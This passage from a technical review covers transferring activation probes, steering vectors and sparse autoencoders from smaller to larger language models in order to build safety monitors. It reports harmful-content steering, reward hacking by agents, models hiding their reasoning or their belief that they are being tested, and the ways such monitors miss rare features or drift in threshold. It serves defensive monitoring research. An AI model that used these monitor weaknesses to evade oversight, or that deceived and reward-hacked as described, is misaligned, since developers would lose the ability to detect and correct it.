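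Huang and colleagues moved vectors for eleven concepts between three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the moved vectors generally worked about as well as the target model's own. They also moved a vector for harmful content from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2 7B, where it made 86–88% of answers harmful. The larger model's own vector made 88% harmful, and without steering none were. In the small model, the vector made at most 54% of answers harmful, so the small model contained a useful direction even though it responded to that direction less.

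In these tests, the researchers fitted the map on texts about the same concept as the vector. When they used texts about other concepts instead, the share of harmful answers among the 7–8B models fell from 88–98% to 32–94%, depending on the pair. This agrees with the language results, in which a map did worse on material that was rare in its training text.

### Sparse autoencoders

Moving an SAE requires both rules, because its encoder reads activations and its decoder writes them. Chen and colleagues moved SAEs between their three pairs of models without further training. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 17% on Pythia 70M to 52% on Pythia 160M, from 11% to 39% in the GPT-2 pair, and from 21% to 42% in the Gemma 2 pair. One reason is that a moved SAE can read and write only as many dimensions as the small model has.

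A moved SAE is still a good starting point for training a new one. On Pythia 160M, starting from a moved SAE took 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, including the computation used to fit the map.

To see which latents moved well, the researchers then rewrote sentences to keep the grammar but change the topic, for example from buying fruit to keeping pets. They called a latent *structural* if it responded to every version and *semantic* if it responded to only some. They scored each move by how closely the latent's estimated effect on the next token matched in the two models. Structural latents mostly moved well. Semantic latents varied more, with some moving very well and others hardly at all. The researchers suggest that larger models may use many of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, the meanings a moved probe would be most likely to miss.

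### Using shared texts instead of a map

Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of texts, called *anchors*, which avoids fitting a map between the models. Both models process the same anchors, typically 300. For a new text x, the first coordinate is the angle between the model's activation on x and its activation on the first anchor, and so on for the rest. Every model then produces 300 coordinates, whatever its width, and a probe trained on one model's coordinates works unchanged on another's. They join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so they don't need to match layers between models.

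This method also has a dimension limit. Each angle depends only on the activation's length and its dot product with one anchor, so 300 anchors can capture at most 300 directions and the activation's overall length.

The tests of probe transfer used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Probes that predicted the correct answer to two-choice exam questions had an average AUROC of 0.962 on their own model and 0.959 on other models. On TruthfulQA, the average fell from 0.891 to 0.725 when probes were moved to other models, so they kept only 58% of their improvement over guessing. Transfer could fail even when a probe trained on the target model detected the same property well.

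This work also includes the largest difference in size, between a 1B and a 70B Llama model. A probe moved from the 1B model to the 70B one had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for the 70B model's own probe. A probe moved in the opposite direction performed close to chance. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer is weak for some models that do badly on the task itself, which may explain why the two directions differ.

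### Does the loss grow with the size gap?

The table lists moves to larger models in order of size ratio, calculated from the models' names.

| Source | What moved | Models | Size ratio | Compared with the target's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truth and sentiment probes | 8B to 12B, three families | 1.1–1.5 | 81–91% of above-chance AUROC |
| Chen and colleagues | Probes for eight datasets | Pythia 70M to 160M | 2.3 | Similar accuracy |
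| Chen and colleagues | Language steering vectors | Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 4.5 | 18% success against 54%, eleven languages |
| Bello and colleagues | Behaviour steering vectors | Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 4.5 | Similar effect on most tasks |
| Lee and Kondor | Sentiment probe | Pythia 70M to 410M | 5.9 | 98.9% of AUROC |
| Lee and colleagues | Behaviour steering vectors | Llama 3 1B to 8B | 8 | Similar effect in most cases |
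| Huang and colleagues | Steering vector for harmful content | Qwen2 0.5B to 7B | 14 | 86–88% harmful answers against 88% |
| Bakker and Louizos | Probe on angles to anchors | Llama 1B to 70B | 70 | AUROC of 0.948 against 0.960 |

The loss does not tend to grow with the size ratio, but the rows differ in too many ways to settle the question. The probes moved between the most similar sizes lost more than those moved across larger gaps, probably because they also changed model family. Chen et al. and Bello et al. used the same pair of sizes and got very different results, so the concept and the map's training text can matter more than the size gap.

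Moving the same probe to several larger models in one family gives a cleaner comparison. Lee and Kondor did this with their sentiment probe, but sentiment is a common concept that even a 70M model represents well. A harder test would be to move a probe for a rare concept from one small model to every larger model in its family, using maps fitted on the same text.

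## What the size trends mean for a transferred monitor

Probes trained on larger models usually work better, but a probe moved from a small model doesn't automatically share that advantage, because even a perfect map between the models would only make it as accurate as it was on the small model. In Wu and Wei's truth task, a probe moved perfectly from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 72B would have about three times the error of a probe trained on the 72B model. So before moving a probe, developers should check whether they could train a new one.

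### Directions, labels and recipes

A team with a good monitor on a small model can carry over:

- the *direction*, meaning the probe's weights, translated through a map between the two models;
- the *labels*, meaning the texts used to train the probe, each marked as a positive or negative example;
- the *recipe*, meaning the procedure for collecting examples, choosing layers and tokens, training the probe and setting its threshold.

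Moving the direction lets a team reuse a probe without retraining it. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) gives this as one purpose of such maps. But retraining a linear probe takes little work if the texts already have labels. The team just needs to run them through the larger model and fit new weights, and ten thousand texts of 500 tokens each come to only 5 million tokens.

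Wu and Wei ran the same labelled texts through 20 models, although they write that retraining a probe for a new model requires new labels. Larger models also tended to need fewer labels, so a set that was big enough for the small model will usually be enough for the large one.

The monitor's probe design may need to change with model size. Wu and Wei's laws, based on results from Qwen2.5 models up to 14B, predicted that on the 32B model, the probe that reads all layers would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels. It overtook it at 9,100. Across models and tasks, using the laws to choose a design gave the better one, or one with nearly the same error, 82% of the time, compared with 68% for always switching to the all-layer probe at 10,000 labels.

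### Labels for a model's own behaviour

The label "this message asks how to make a weapon" describes only the text, so it stays correct whichever model processes the text. The label "this answer is a lie" also depends on what the model that gave the answer had learned. If a small model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it learned the wrong fact, the answer is a mistake rather than a lie. A larger model that has learned that the capital is Canberra may be lying if it gives the same answer. Running the small model's labeled answers through the larger model would therefore keep labels that no longer apply.

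Without moving the direction, the team would need examples of the larger model's own deception. If the model deceives in one task out of 100,000, finding 100 examples means checking about 10 million tasks. Fitting a map to move the direction needs only unlabelled text, so moving it is most useful when deception is this rare.

A transferred probe can also help a team collect labels for a new one. Suppose 1 in 100,000 tasks is deceptive, and the probe flags 1% of all tasks and catches 80% of the deceptive ones. To find 100 deceptive examples, reviewers would have to check about 125,000 flagged tasks, compared with 10 million tasks chosen at random. These examples would all be of kinds the probe already detects, so reviewers should also check some unflagged tasks.

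Sometimes a team can rebuild a monitor for a new model by repeating the method that produced the original. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut, such as copying the answer key. The researchers found a direction for it by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples, which another team could run through a new model. They report that their probes worked well outside their training data and caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. Fresh examples are also easy to find, because reward hacking occurred in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Rare kinds of deception are harder to study this way.

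### How a moved probe can fail on a cleaner model

The small model may not represent the concept at all. Boxo and colleagues' deception probes, for example, did no better than chance on 1.5B models. A chance-level score is easier to notice than a probe that scores well by detecting something else, such as a truth probe that detects words that often occur together. In that case, the map transfers the wrong feature to the larger model, and the probe misses the larger model's truth direction even if the larger model represents truth cleanly.

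The larger model may also split one coarse concept into several, as larger image networks did with cars. Suppose a small model has one feature that responds equally to counterfeit money and stage money, while the larger model has a separate feature for each, with strengths f and s. An accurate map estimates the small model's feature as f + s, so the transferred probe still responds equally to both, whereas a probe trained on the larger model could read f alone.

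A map fitted on ordinary text may work poorly on rare cases. *PRISM* (2026), which moves directions for interventions from a smaller model to a larger one, fits its map only on harmless texts. It first reduces each model's activations to the directions along which they vary most. A map for probes fitted in the same way could lose a rare feature completely. Suppose a feature has strength 10 when present but occurs in only one text in 10,000. Its variance is about 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01. If every direction the map keeps has a variance of at least 0.1, and the feature is at right angles to all of them, no probe moved with the map can detect it.

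Adding unlabelled texts about the target concept would make this less likely. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* trains a network that adapts the map to each input. This could also help, but the network's training texts would still have to include the rare cases.

### When the old threshold no longer works

A transferred probe can rank messages as well as before but give far more false alarms, because its scores may shift. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful messages score 4 points higher on average. A team sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless messages exceed it. The table shows what happens to a million harmless messages and 1,000 harmful ones if all the scores then rise by 0.45.

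| Scores on the larger model | False alarms | Harmful messages caught | Flagged messages per harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,000 | 953 | 11 |
| 0.45 higher | 30,000 | 983 | 32 |
| 0.45 lower | 2,800 | 890 | 4 |

The AUROC is 0.998 in every row. When scores rise, the false alarm rate goes from 1% to 3%, and reviewers have to read nearly three times as many messages for each harmful one. When scores fall, the number of harmful messages missed rises from 47 to 110, but this is easier to overlook because fewer false alarms look like an improvement.

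The remedy is to reset the threshold using harmless messages processed by the larger model. With 10,000 messages, a 1% false-alarm rate gives about 100 false alarms, with a standard error of about 10, so the team would know the rate to within roughly a tenth of its value. Measuring a 0.1% rate equally precisely takes 100,000 messages. Resetting the threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks messages, so it can't fix a probe that ranks them badly.

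### Activation monitors in use

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping users make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An all-layer probe scores the exchange while the model writes. If the score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Wu and Wei based their CC++ probe on this system's all-layer probe.

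In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Probes use little enough compute to screen every exchange. For a 27-billion-parameter model, an all-layer probe needs under a million operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

This design would reduce the effect of a shift in the probe's scores. Extra false alarms from the probe would mostly use more computation, because the second classifier checks them before the system refuses anything. But the probe's score also counts towards the final decision, so the shift could still cause some wrong refusals.

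The researchers developed the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the probe in the final system uses Sonnet 4.5's activations. Their labels mark whether an exchange is harmful, which doesn't depend on the model being probed, so they could train a probe on Sonnet 4.5 with the same method instead of transferring a direction from Sonnet 4.

Their results also show that the same threshold can produce different refusal rates on different text. They set two earlier systems, neither of which used probes, to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A team that sets a transferred probe's threshold on public conversations could see a similar difference in production.

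Developers also use probes to monitor their own AI agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

Interest in reading activations has grown because outputs and written reasoning may reveal less than they used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to focus on understanding neural networks completely, now prioritizes nearer-term safety work, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

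In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a tool to translate activations into text and used it to test Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Since the tool starts from copies of the model it studies, a team would reuse the training method but train a new tool for each model.

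Some monitors that don't read activations are easier to carry over. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The same instruction can be given to a new model, and the assessments improve as models become more capable. But the method depends on what the model writes, so it can't replace activation monitors for problems the model doesn't mention.

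### Neurons as detectors without labels

Shone and Dunlap's neuron detectors don't need labels or a map between models' neurons. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate each one most, an automated description of it, and an estimate of what it contributes to the model's output. A team could repeat this on a larger model even if that model had no counterparts to the small model's neurons.

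These detectors usually do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are most useful when a team has no labels or wants an independent check on a transferred probe.

Neurons may also help when a developer turns a base model into a chat model, a step that made probes for sycophantic lying less accurate. Both versions have the same set of neurons, and Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. A detector chosen on the base model might therefore still work on the chat model, but the developer would need to test it.

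### A test plan for a moved monitor

1. *Test the original probe on the small model.* Use minimal pairs, along with negations and unfamiliar topics. If the probe fails here, there is no reason to move it.

2. *Check the map without labels.* Run new texts through both models and measure how closely the moved probe's scores match the original's. Do this separately for ordinary text and for text about the target concept. A close match on ordinary text alone suggests that the map needs more examples of the rare cases.

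3. *Compare the moved probe with the alternatives.* These include a probe trained on the larger model with whatever labels are available, a neuron detector, and a classifier that reads only the text. For deception, the test needs examples of the larger model's own behaviour, even if there are too few to train on.

4. *Count misses separately for each kind of case.* A high average can hide a kind that the probe never detects. Even if it catches all 30 examples of one kind, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

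5. *Set a new threshold.* Use harmless messages from the setting where the monitor will run, processed by the larger model. Then run the monitor on live traffic without letting it block anything, and have reviewers check a sample of both flagged and unflagged messages.

6. *Repeat the tests on the sizes in between and after any further training.* This would show where the moved probe starts to lose accuracy. If a probe trained on the larger model does better on the same test cases, the team should switch to that one.
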